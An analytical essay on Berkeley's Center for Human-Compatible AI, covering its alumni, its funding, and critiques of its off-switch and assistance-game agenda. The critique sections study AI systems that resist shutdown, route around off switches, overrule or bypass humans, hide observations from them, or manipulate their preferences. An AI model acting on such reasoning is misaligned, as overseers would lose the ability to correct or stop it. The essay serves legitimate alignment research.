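CHAI lists 22 alumni, mostly former PhD students but also postdocs, engineers and one director of partnerships. The table sorts them by their latest listed post and by the year they left. In the table, "AI developers" means Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

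| Latest listed post | Left 2017–2022 | Left 2023–2024 | No date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Safety organisations | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Universities | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Other or not given | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 2 | 22 |

Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis and Alex Turner went to Google DeepMind, and Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins went to OpenAI. Smitha Milli is at Meta and Cody Wild is at Google. Others work at safety organisations. Adam Gleave founded FAR AI, where Vael Gates also works. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Lawrence Chan evaluates language models at METR, and Daniel Filan is a research manager at MATS, which runs a mentoring programme for safety researchers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the centre's founding papers, became a professor at MIT. Other alumni teach at Stanford, Princeton, Oregon State and the University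 of Southern California.

People who left after 2022 appear more likely to work for an AI developer than those who left earlier. Of the 13 people who left by the end of 2022, 3 now work for an AI developer and 5 are at universities. Of the 7 who left in 2023 or 2024, 4 now work for an AI developer and 1 is at a university.

The numbers are so small that two or three people choosing differently would remove most of the difference. The table also lists current posts rather than first ones, and some of the earlier leavers have had time to move again. Gates first went to Stanford, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who now runs a company called Hortus AI, first went to Cornell Tech. Russell's progress reports list first jobs. Four of the six people he counted as new graduates in the 2022 report had gone to universities, as had two of the four in the 2023 report. One of those two, Andrea Bajcsy, became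 a professor at Carnegie Mellon but is missing from the alumni list. So is Scott Emmons, a former student of Russell's now at Google DeepMind, who is listed as an affiliate instead.

There was probably some drift towards companies, since both people who left in 2024 went to OpenAI. But the drift was smaller than it looks in the table, and Shah had gone to DeepMind two years before ChatGPT was released.

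Several of those who joined companies kept working on safety. CHAI lists Shah on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, Turner on its scalable alignment team and Toyer on OpenAI's model safety team. Their work there helps show whether the companies absorbed CHAI's ideas.

Alumni who become professors can train the centre's next researchers, which alumni at companies seldom can. Dorsa Sadigh finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 and went to Stanford, where she supervised Erdem Bıyık. He then came to Berkeley as a postdoc under Russell and Anca Dragan before taking his own post in Southern California. Hadfield-Menell advised Julian Yocum at MIT, and Yocum started a PhD at the centre in 2024. Hadfield-Menell's group has also stayed close to the original agenda. When Open Philanthropy gave $30,000 towards its work, it listed value learning first among the group's subjects. If fewer graduates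 become professors, the centre may in time have fewer recruits who already know its ideas.

### The founding faculty

All but one of the eight professors named in the founding grant, Joseph Halpern of Cornell, are still on the faculty list. The three additions, none of whom became known for work on value learning, are Lombrozo; Emma Pierson, who uses machine learning to study inequality and healthcare; and Serina Chang, who works on AI, public health and social science.

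Two of the founders, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, took jobs at Google DeepMind and Amazon respectively, but CHAI's entries for them don't mention these jobs. Dragan evidently kept her Berkeley laboratory, because Open Philanthropy still named her as the lab's leader in February 2025. Abbeel had already combined his professorship with an industry job when the centre was starting, as a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017.

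These two matter more than most because they helped write the founding papers. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell wrote the off-switch paper. Since then, all but Russell have left the centre or taken a post at a large AI company. The centre now relies more heavily on Russell, though the others haven't necessarily given up on the idea, because a professor with two jobs can still supervise students and write papers.

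### The postdocs

Postdocs are a useful sign of a centre's direction because it can hire them quickly and they bring their own research interests. CHAI lists seven current research fellows, and two more, Turner and Bıyık, came in 2022 and left in 2023. All nine seem to have started in 2022 or later, since the only postdoc Russell reported hiring in the previous eighteen months was Justin Svegliato, now a research scientist at the centre.

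Three of the nine came to the centre with an interest in how capable systems go wrong:

- Ben Plaut, from Stanford, studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs. He thinks that many safety failures are cases of misgeneralisation.
- Michael Cohen, from Oxford, has worked out conditions under which advanced planning agents would escape human control in order to control their own inputs. He has also designed idealised agents that avoid those conditions.
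- Turner wanted to know how rewards during training shape the circuits that form inside a network.

Two others worked on learning from people. Bıyık worked on robots that choose their questions to learn a person's preferences efficiently. Khanh Nguyen came from language research, where he had built agents that learn from written feedback and ask questions when they are uncertain. Before that, he had worked on reinforcement learning from human ratings for generating text, the approach that became RLHF and a rival to the centre's own. After the centre hired him, he and Plaut wrote the papers on agents that ask for help.

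The rest are more varied. Cameron Allen, from Brown, studies how agents form abstractions. Paria Rashidinejad, a graduate of the centre, works on reinforcement learning theory. George Obaido applies machine learning to social problems and has published on diagnosing hepatitis B. Brian Judge is a political scientist who studies AI governance. His appointment is part of a wider growth in policy work that also includes two research associates with backgrounds in the social study of technology and an intern who is building an AI policy tracker.

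None of the nine biographies mentions assistance games, though those of three of the 21 graduate students do. Cassidy Laidlaw works on solving the games at larger scale, Arnaud Fickinger works on adding social choice to them, and Mark Bedaywi, who arrived in 2024, lists them among his current interests. An intern also worked with Emmons on extending the theory to cases where the machine sees more than the human. Biographies are short and go out of date, but these suggest that Russell and a few students now do most of the work on the centre's original idea.

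### The founding grant

Open Philanthropy (2016) gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre. The first possible research topic it listed was value alignment, for example through inverse reinforcement learning from text and video. But it funded the centre mainly to establish AI safety as an academic field, rather than to support any particular method, and it believed philanthropists had often built fields partly by creating new academic centres. It also knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused than Russell on reducing the risks of advanced AI.

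Russell estimated that with full funding the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He already had about $2.1 million from other sources, most of it from the Leverhulme Trust and spread over ten years, but he had committed or would soon commit most of that money. Open Philanthropy was cautious about how fast the centre would grow. It estimated a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among the funder's technical advisers.

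### A centre with one main funder

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021 with a grant more than twice as large. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the award to January, and its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a small supplement between the two grants. Other money reached the centre through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that buys equipment and employs people on its behalf, including Russell's assistant.

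| Date | Amount | Purpose | Grant page |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Launch, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers, through BERI | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | Students and postdocs | Good Ventures |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | Researchers and general support, through BERI | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
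| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | Computing cluster and its upkeep, through BERI | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 | Interns, through BERI | Open Philanthropy |

These grants add up to about $20.3 million, of which $17.7 million went directly to the university. The total is a minimum because it excludes an earlier grant to BERI for its work with the centre in 2017. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on a site for the effective altruism movement, gives a commonly quoted figure of over $17.1 million in Open Philanthropy support by June 2022. That is about $600,000 less than the direct grants to the university, probably because Open Philanthropy revised the amount of the renewal in April 2024.

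The founding grant was worth about $1.1 million a year and the renewal about $2.4 million, which is about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had hoped to spend. The renewal could pay for a few dozen students and postdocs, but not for training language models on the scale of the big companies.

Other donors gave much less. By June 2022 the centre had received nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money came originally from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, and over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. The second sum probably includes the $48,000 for research engineers listed in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). These donors belonged to the same community as the centre's staff, and Critch co-founded BERI and helped start the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

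The US government has contributed little to the centre itself. In 2016 Russell applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant of $7 million to $10 million over ten years. He apparently did not get it, because both later progress reports describe the centre as relying on gifts. The NSF award for the 2022 workshop on provably safe AI was $93,856, less than half a per cent of what Open Philanthropy has given.

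Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, funded the turn towards proof. In 2022 it awarded Russell a senior fellowship to work with two Berkeley colleagues on AI that he described in its *Community Perspective* as "well-founded, interpretable, and provably safe". Their main tool is probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes down assumptions about an uncertain world and the computer calculates what follows from them.

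### Grants since 2023

Counting from the date of the award, the five-year renewal would have run out around the start of 2026. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, does not appear to have announced another grant to the centre itself. It has continued to fund people connected with the centre through their own laboratories. In February 2025 it gave $775,000 to Dragan's group, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025).

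Two more grants followed within months. One provided $2,587,634 for computing in the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, an affiliate of the centre (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, 2025). The other provided $499,597 for Pierson to study how the most advanced models behave (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior*, 2025). Together the three grants come to almost $3.9 million. The funder was still supporting Berkeley, but through grants to particular projects and laboratories, at least one of them directly about language models.

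The alumni's organisations have also received large sums from the same donors. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) records a grant of $28,675,000 from Coefficient Giving to Gleave's FAR AI in September 2025. That grant is larger than everything in the table above.

Tallinn's money follows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list the centre as a recipient, although the centre may not have applied and the fund did not list every award. The five alumni at safety organisations all work at FAR AI, METR, the Center for AI Safety or MATS, which together were to receive about $2 million. More than half of that depended on other donors giving too.

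### Why people left

In 2016, Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would lead more researchers to make their careers in AI safety. By that standard, Shah's move to DeepMind and Gleave's founding of FAR AI are successes, since building a field requires some graduates to work elsewhere.

The departures are much weaker evidence about assistance games. PhD students always leave, and where they go depends largely on who is hiring. A graduate who had decided in 2023 that the theory was a dead end had good reason to join an AI company, but so did one who wanted to try it on the largest models. A useful comparison would be with Berkeley AI graduates who had never worked on value learning. If both groups joined the same companies at the same rate, the companies were hiring people for their knowledge of machine learning, whatever those people thought of the centre's ideas.

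## The view that the agenda was refuted

Where graduates find jobs is weak evidence of whether a theory is any good. The arguments against it are better evidence, and researchers at the centre wrote some of the most damaging ones. Whether the agenda was refuted depends on which part of it is meant. The off-switch theorem is mathematics, and nobody seems to have found a mistake in it. Russell's proposed solution goes beyond the theorem. He wants engineers to keep machines correctable by making them uncertain about what people want. Both rest on a framing of the problem in which θ encodes a person's wants and the machine has to find out θ and act on it. Most of the objections apply to the solution but not the theorem, and a few are to the framing.

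### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection is the problem of fully updated deference, raised by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares later ran.

In the off-switch game, a machine defers because the human's decision carries information, which becomes less useful as the machine learns more. In the example of the box of old papers, the robot should stop asking its owner once the owner's error rate reaches $2(1-p)/(2-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the papers are junk. This break-even rate falls as $p$ rises, and it dropped from one in three to about one in fifty once the robot was 99 per cent sure the papers were junk.

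| Probability of junk | Gain from asking an owner who never errs | Error rate above which the robot should not ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 0.02% |

Hardly anyone is right 9,998 times in 10,000 about what to throw away. A robot that keeps learning will therefore reach a point where it should stop letting her switch it off, even though its design hasn't changed.

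Yudkowsky's argument goes further, because the robot need not wait until it is sure. An Astral Codex Ten post, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), illustrates it with a deliberately silly AI that has a few theories about which office supplies humans want, and in which colour. The post first presents the centre's case. With two equally likely theories, the AI can expect to achieve only half the possible value by guessing, so it should let humans switch it off if they would achieve more than half by themselves. With a million theories, it should do so even if they would achieve far less.

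But the AI can instead refuse to be switched off, keep gathering information about what humans want, and then act on what it has learned. If its designers made a mistake and its actual goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, it needs people only until it learns the colour.

The example of the box of papers shows the same thing. Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure the papers are junk and its owner is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Letting her decide is worth 8 − 12 × 0.05 = 7.4. Suppose the robot could also read her letters, after which it would be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. Keeping her away from the switch, reading the letters and then deciding is worth 8 − 12 × 0.01 = 7.88. The robot should do that unless the snooping itself harms her by more than 0.48.

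Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this gap. At the end of the off-switch paper, they point out that the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective in their model. With other sources, they write, the machine may have reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide. The objection therefore counts against the hope that uncertainty will keep a machine correctable for as long as anyone needs to correct it, but not against the theorem, which covers a single decision under stated conditions.

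The centre's researchers have mostly answered that a well-informed machine should need less correction. Filan (2021) raised the objection in an interview with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, suggesting that the machine must at some point have learned all it can from human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell replied that people's preferences may drift, which would leave something to learn. He added that if the designers had set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty had gone, "you do actually not need an off switch". He also thought results like these suggest that it is probably a mistake to build systems that behave, in the limit, like fully rational agents.

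Russell gave a fuller reply in the 2022 exchange. His machine starts from a weak prior, which spreads probability widely, and it acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing while it narrows down the possibilities. It could become certain of a terrible objective only if somebody had given every better one a probability of zero. Even if the prior ruled out the true objective but allowed one that was 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

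He also addressed the extra option, arguing that watching and learning is itself an action. Nobody has a reason to stop it if it is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it might do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the machine should ask about that too.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more evidence worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. It can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up with an average objective far from what they value. For a machine built on such a rule, he argued, "it's never the best course of action to let yourself be shut down".

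The two men agree that a machine that has learned the right target doesn't need a switch, and that one heading for the wrong target won't respect it. They disagree about how likely the wrong target is and how bad it would be. Russell's 0.1 per cent is reassuring if designers get the weights of things slightly wrong, but much less so if they leave things out. Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that when a machine's objective omits some of what a person cares about, and the omitted things compete for resources with the included ones, optimising hard enough can make that person arbitrarily worse off.

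Russell clearly won one point. The post argues that value learning only moves the difficulty up a level, because somebody still has to write the rule for working out what people want. Russell replied that writing a square-root algorithm does the same, yet is real progress for anyone who needs the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed, since a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, and denied only that it helps with shutdown.

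### When the prior is wrong

An off switch is mainly for cases where the designers have made some other mistake. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out what a value-learning machine does in such cases.

In his game, the human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and both are equally likely. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one machine out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 whatever θ is, so the machine takes the risky action even if the human tells it the value of θ.

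A faulty machine meets θ = 1 in 5 per cent of games and loses 50 each time, which takes 2.5 off the average. Since the human can never get more than 2 from any other game, the average is negative however she plays. Carey then added an off switch in several ways:

- If the machine decides for itself whether to obey the switch, nothing changes. By its own faulty calculation, carrying on is worth 2 or 54 and stopping is worth 0.
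- If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine heads for the risky one. Her average rises to 0.9.
- If the machine can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the switch, the faulty version takes that route and her average is negative again.
- If the programmers pay the machine a large reward for shutting down, the working machines shut down as well and she gets nothing.
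- If they pay it exactly what it would have earned by carrying on, everything depends on trifles. The machine keeps the switch if avoiding it costs a little, and avoids it if it can use the switch's parts for something else.

The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the machine's beliefs about θ are correct given its evidence. Carey says that an error in the prior would do the same damage as the wrong sign. He also examines a safeguard that Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed, in which the machine obeys for a trial period and then checks whether its model has predicted the human's orders. A machine that mistakenly treats two different actions as one can pass that test perfectly and still choose the worse of the two forever.

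He concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the program was badly wrong. He also wanted the machine to have no incentive to remove the module, and he thought it quite feasible to describe such a machine within the CIRL framework. His paper criticizes the proposed solution but keeps the framing of assistance games, though it is often taken as an attack on them.

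People at the centre accepted much of this. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Andrew Critch co-wrote, repeats Carey's finding without disputing it. Milli and colleagues had found something similar when studying obedience, in work that Hadfield-Menell described in the interview with Filan. In each round of their simulation, a person picked one of ten actions and told the robot to take it. A robot that weighed her orders against its own estimate did better than one that simply obeyed, until the researchers hid some of the features she cared about. With enough of them missing, the robot could disobey in the first round and might never recover. Irrelevant extra features were fairly harmless, because the robot eventually ruled them out.

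Hadfield-Menell drew a practical rule from this. If designers have probably identified everything that matters, as may be the case with a self-driving car, the machine can decide when to defer. Otherwise it should obey, at least for a long initial period. The rule is sensible, but someone still has to judge which case applies, and a designer who has forgotten a feature is unlikely to notice. A machine that allows for many possible features also needs much more information from people before it is useful.

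The machine can stop deferring even when nobody has made a programming error. The philosophy paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses Russell's example of Rob, an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is always right, and 40.5 − 41ε if it is wrong with probability ε. Rob should therefore book without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. Alice's error rate could easily be higher than that, since she may mishear, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants.

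Neth also distinguishes learning what someone wants from deferring to them, which the off-switch paper had conflated. The classical theorem about free information applies to someone who learns something and is then free to choose, whereas a Rob who defers has to do what Alice says. With ε at 2 per cent, Rob loses nothing by listening to her answer, since he will book the hotel either way, but he does lose by being bound to it. A machine can therefore value information about people's wishes and still overrule them.

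Neth considers the obvious reply that if Alice's answers are unreliable and Rob's estimate is good, then Rob *ought* to overrule her. Milli and colleagues had made much the same point. But Rob's estimate depends on his prior. The off-switch game was attractive because designers who could not write down the right reward function wouldn't have to, since the machine would defer. Writing down the right prior over reward functions is presumably no easier.

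Benavoli and colleagues describe it as an open question whether designers could choose a prior that makes the machine defer more than it strictly should, and they doubt that people and machines will share a known prior outside the model. The off-switch paper suggests that such a machine would get less done, because it would be more uncertain than the evidence warrants.

Neth concludes from this that provably beneficial AI faces a dilemma. A proof that a machine will always defer needs the strong assumptions that the machine maximises expected utility, is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability, and has perfect access to people's preferences. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so real machines will at best approximate it, and a machine that gives any probability to updating wrongly can have good reason to turn down free information. Weaker assumptions would cover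 more machines but prove very little. The dilemma seriously weakens the claim that such AI can be proved beneficial. It is less of a problem for the idea of machines that learn what people want as they go along, which Neth explicitly does not challenge.

*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's book by someone who had spent two summers at the centre, states the general worry well. The reviewer grants that further research might solve any one of these problems, but worries that an uncertainty-based design needs many parts to be nearly right at once: the prior, the model of human error, and the machine's way of identifying which object in the world is the person it serves. The reviewer prefers a machine that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after long thought, arguing that slightly mispredicting her approval would probably make the machine less useful without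 turning it against her. Commenters replied that "after long thought" is also hard to specify.

### Wants and mistakes look alike

Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann generalised this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns wants into actions, and proved that any behaviour fits any reward function given a suitable planner. Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be, such as that the person wants nothing at all or always does the opposite of what she wants. More observation doesn't help either, since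 all the explanations predict the same behaviour. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* applies the point to proposals like Russell's, arguing that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself because almost the entire problem lies in deciding how to update it.

Hadfield-Menell does not dispute the result. He told Filan that a certain pattern of firing in someone's brain might be anticipation of ice cream, or it might be the trigger for a tic that she hates and can't stop. Nobody can tell which by observing her without also assuming something about what is good for her. In the assistance game, the human model can supply that assumption. The theorem about deference and the framing therefore still stand, but a machine cannot learn the human model from behaviour alone. When Rohin Shah and others at the centre tried to learn people's biases from data in 2019, they still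 had to assume either that people were close to optimal or that the machine already knew what people wanted in some tasks.

How much this matters in practice depends on how controversial the assumptions have to be. Few would object to assuming that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, or that people mostly mean what they say, and these assumptions would rule out the absurd explanations. Subtler questions would remain, such as whether a person who smokes wants to smoke or is making a mistake, which smokers themselves disagree about.

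The assistance game does offer a remedy for a milder version of the problem, which arises even when a person makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* contains a lemma about a machine that interprets people as if nobody were watching them. Suppose someone makes tea. If she wants tea specifically, that is her only good action, but if she would like any hot drink, tea and coffee are equally good. A machine that began with the two goals equally likely will now put the probability that she wants tea specifically at 2/3, and however perfectly she acts, that one observation cannot raise it further. The paper calls this an inference ceiling and connects it with incorrigibility, because the machine may keep allowing for a goal she does not have. But a person who knows the machine is watching can give clearer evidence of her goal, for example by pushing the coffee jar to the back of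 the cupboard. That kind of teaching was the main point of the 2016 paper on assistance games.

### What the human cannot see

The off-switch theorem assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a less informed human for later work. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a later paper from the centre, takes up that case. Its authors include Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani, Mark Bedaywi, Scott Emmons and Russell.

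The game is the same as the old one, except that the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. Suppose, for example, that only the robot can see whether a box of papers is mouldy, and only the owner knows whether she needs them. Mould is bad for the house, so throwing out a mouldy box has some value to her even if she needs the papers. The table gives the value of throwing the box out in each of the four cases, which are equally likely.

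| | Owner doesn't need the papers | Owner needs the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mouldy | +20 | +5 |
| Dry | +10 | −20 |

If the robot always asks and cannot mention the mould, an owner who needs the papers will refuse, because she would lose 7.5 on average by agreeing. The average value is then (20 + 10)/4 = 7.5. If the robot instead throws out mouldy boxes without asking and asks only about dry ones, the owner, who understands the arrangement, knows that any box she is asked about is dry. The average value is then (20 + 5 + 10)/4 = 8.75.

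In this example the owner is perfectly rational and the robot aims only at her good, yet in the best joint strategy it acts without deferring to her half the time. Garber and colleagues proved that this can happen in general. Better communication never lowers what the pair can achieve together, and here the robot could solve the problem by saying "mould". But Garber and colleagues also found that a limited channel can make the robot defer less than it would with no channel, because messages allow new joint strategies in which it bypasses her more often.

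The original theorem is still true, but its natural extension to a human with incomplete information is false. This counts heavily against the proposed solution, because people worry about shutdown mainly with machines that know far more than they do. The robot in the example arguably does nothing wrong, since its owner comes out ahead, but she can't tell whether a robot is bypassing her because it knows about the mould or because it has the wrong prior.

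In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Russell studied assistance games in which both players see only part of the world. They found three kinds of case in which a machine that shares the human's goal would still have reason to hide things from her.

The first kind arises even when the human plays optimally and the machine has an equally good action that hides nothing. By choosing to hide something, the machine can signal what it knows. This appears to contradict the rule that free information never hurts. Emmons and colleagues reconciled the two by judging interference over the machine's whole policy instead of action by action.

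In the second kind, the human does whatever is best for her at the moment, and the machine hides things to find out what she likes. Say an assistant will soon order 50 notebooks for someone who prefers either ruled or plain paper, and each notebook of the wrong kind is worth 1 less to her. She is about to buy a single notebook herself, and the ruled ones are discounted by 3. If she sees the discount, she will buy ruled whatever her taste, so the assistant will learn nothing and its guess will leave her 25 worse off on average. If it hides the discount, she loses at most 3 and it gets the order right. The assistant has no reason to hide the discount if she can tell it what she likes, or if she plays optimally, which here means choosing by taste because she knows it is watching.

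In the third kind, a person errs at random, more often when her options look close in value. She will sometimes choose better if she knows less, so a machine acting in her interest may withhold information from her.

These two papers, both co-written by Russell, probably undermined the centre's early hopes more precisely than anything from outside. Whether they count as refutations depends on what assistance games are for. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that building a present-day system as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce existential risk by itself, because current methods of inference can't track the right kinds of uncertainty. On that view, the framework is useful because it lets its inventors prove where a well-meaning machine will hide things. But Russell had hoped it would replace the standard model, and the results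 count against that hope.

### What language models already know

The arguments so far all assume that learning what people want is a large part of the problem. Matthew Barnett questioned this in an October 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He observed that GPT-4 can read a plain description of an outcome and judge whether it is good about as well as most people can. It learned this largely from text, without anyone running inverse reinforcement learning on human behaviour. Earlier writers on AI risk had treated specifying human values as one of the hardest parts of the problem, and Barnett thought they should now admit that it had turned out easier than they expected.

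He aimed the argument at Yudkowsky, Soares and others around MIRI, but it arguably applies more strongly to the centre, which built its programme around value learning. Any decent language model can explain that King Midas would be unable to eat if everything he touched turned to gold, or that people don't want their vases broken.

MIRI's side replied that they had always expected a capable AI to *know* what people value, and that the difficulty was making it act on that knowledge. Barnett had anticipated this reply and made a stronger claim than that AI understands people. He argued that engineers now have something close to a usable value function, which they can inspect and set as another system's objective, and that people had expected this to be very hard to get.

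The distinction between knowing and acting is sound, but it doesn't help the centre much. In an assistance game both players receive the same reward by definition, so a machine that knows θ and ignores it can't occur in the model. If the hard part is getting a trained network to act on θ at all, the theory assumes it is already solved. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* records an exchange in which Yudkowsky had made this objection, saying that nobody knows how to make a modern AI pursue even something as simple as paperclips in the outside world. Russell replied that this was true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

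Barnett's argument weakens the part of the framing in which a machine starts out nearly ignorant of human values and has to work them out from what people do. The machine would still have to learn θ, which in an assistance game stands for what one particular person wants, because text about people in general supplies at most a good starting guess. A language model may have learned that people tend to keep wedding photographs and throw away old electricity bills, but it has no information about what is in this box or how this owner feels about her first marriage.

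That guess could help Russell a great deal. Carey's and Neth's objections depend on a bad prior, and a prior taken from a good language model would be far less likely to leave out something that people obviously care about.

### Critics close to the centre

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, objects to the agenda's framing. Carroll knew the agenda well, having been a doctoral student at the centre. The paper describes most alignment research, including the centre's, as "preferentist". Such research assumes that preferences adequately represent people's values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should be faithful to people's preferences.

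One of their arguments is that some values can't be compared on a single scale. Someone choosing between careers in medicine and music may not prefer either. If she valued the two exactly equally, an extra hundred pounds a year for doctors would lead her to choose medicine. Usually it doesn't, so a reward function, which assigns each option a number, can't represent how she sees the choice. They also argue that a perfectly rational person need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, as doctors and civil servants do, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

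This objection applies directly to Russell's first principle. He can answer that he uses "preferences" for everything people might care about, including fairness and good professional conduct, so θ could encode the standards of a role. But then the word no longer explains much, and the problem of incommensurable values remains because the reward must still be a single number. The critics' alternative is also difficult to apply, since people will disagree about what a role requires in a new case. A machine that follows such standards would have to be uncertain about them and ask people, which is roughly what Russell originally proposed.

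In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Davis Foote, Anand Siththaranjan, Russell and Anca Dragan challenged a different assumption. They extended the usual mathematics of decision-making so that a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the machine does. They then compared eight definitions of what an aligned machine should maximise. Each either gave the machine reason to influence people in ways they might not want or made it too cautious to be useful.

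The two news feeds illustrate both faults. Scoring them by the reader's tastes at the time rewards manipulation, but a machine that went by her original tastes would also refuse her a music course. The paper is a serious problem for any assistance game with a fixed θ. It doesn't favour the centre's rivals, however, because Carroll and colleagues found the same assumption in alignment methods generally. A reward model fitted to last year's ratings also treats preferences as fixed.

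The third group stopped estimating θ. Dragan, who had co-written both founding papers, published *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* in 2024 with Vivek Myers, Evan Ellis, Sergey Levine and Benjamin Eysenbach. Their machine tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions affect what happens next. For example, a robot that follows someone around a building can open doors and clear obstacles without guessing which room she is heading for. Earlier researchers had made this approach work only in small environments. Myers and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how strongly a person's actions predict later states. Their assistant did better than previous methods in grid worlds with obstacles, and it also worked in a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

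Most of the same team applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Their coding assistant writes the predictable stretches of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. It learns this from existing text, without ratings or an inferred reward. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. The study was small and covered only one kind of work, but most papers on assistance games report less testing with real users.

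A survey of safety research, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, lists both papers next to *AssistanceZero*, as part of one agenda. That seems fair, since the machine still serves a person whose goal it doesn't know, and still leaves important decisions to her. The claim the two papers reject is that the machine has to work out her reward function first, and they make a good case in settings like shared coding.

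The box of papers shows the approach's limits. A robot that maximises its owner's empowerment has a reason to leave the box where it is, even if she has longed to get rid of the papers for years, because she can do more with them than without them.

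## The view that the agenda was absorbed

Most of those objections concern hypothetical machines. The assistants that companies have built offer some support for a view more flattering to the centre, that other groups adopted its main ideas but dropped its vocabulary. Russell came close to this view in 2022, when he wrote that many settings explored by other safety groups "can be understood within the assistance-game framework".

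This is weaker evidence of absorption than it seems, because Russell also calls his model strictly more general than the standard one, and a framework that general will fit nearly anything. An ordinary route planner can be described as playing an assistance game in which θ has only one possible value, so it has nothing to learn, but that doesn't show that route planners have absorbed the agenda.

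The claim that the agenda was absorbed is too broad, and it could be narrowed to one of three meanings. It could mean that the people who built today's assistants got ideas from the centre, through its papers or its graduates (*lineage*). It could mean that those assistants contain specific parts of an assistance game, wherever those parts came from (*function*). Or it could mean that researchers still describe their work in the centre's terms (*name*). The claim is strongest for function, though mainly in recent research on when to ask questions and much less in the RLHF that made assistants popular.

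### Where RLHF came from

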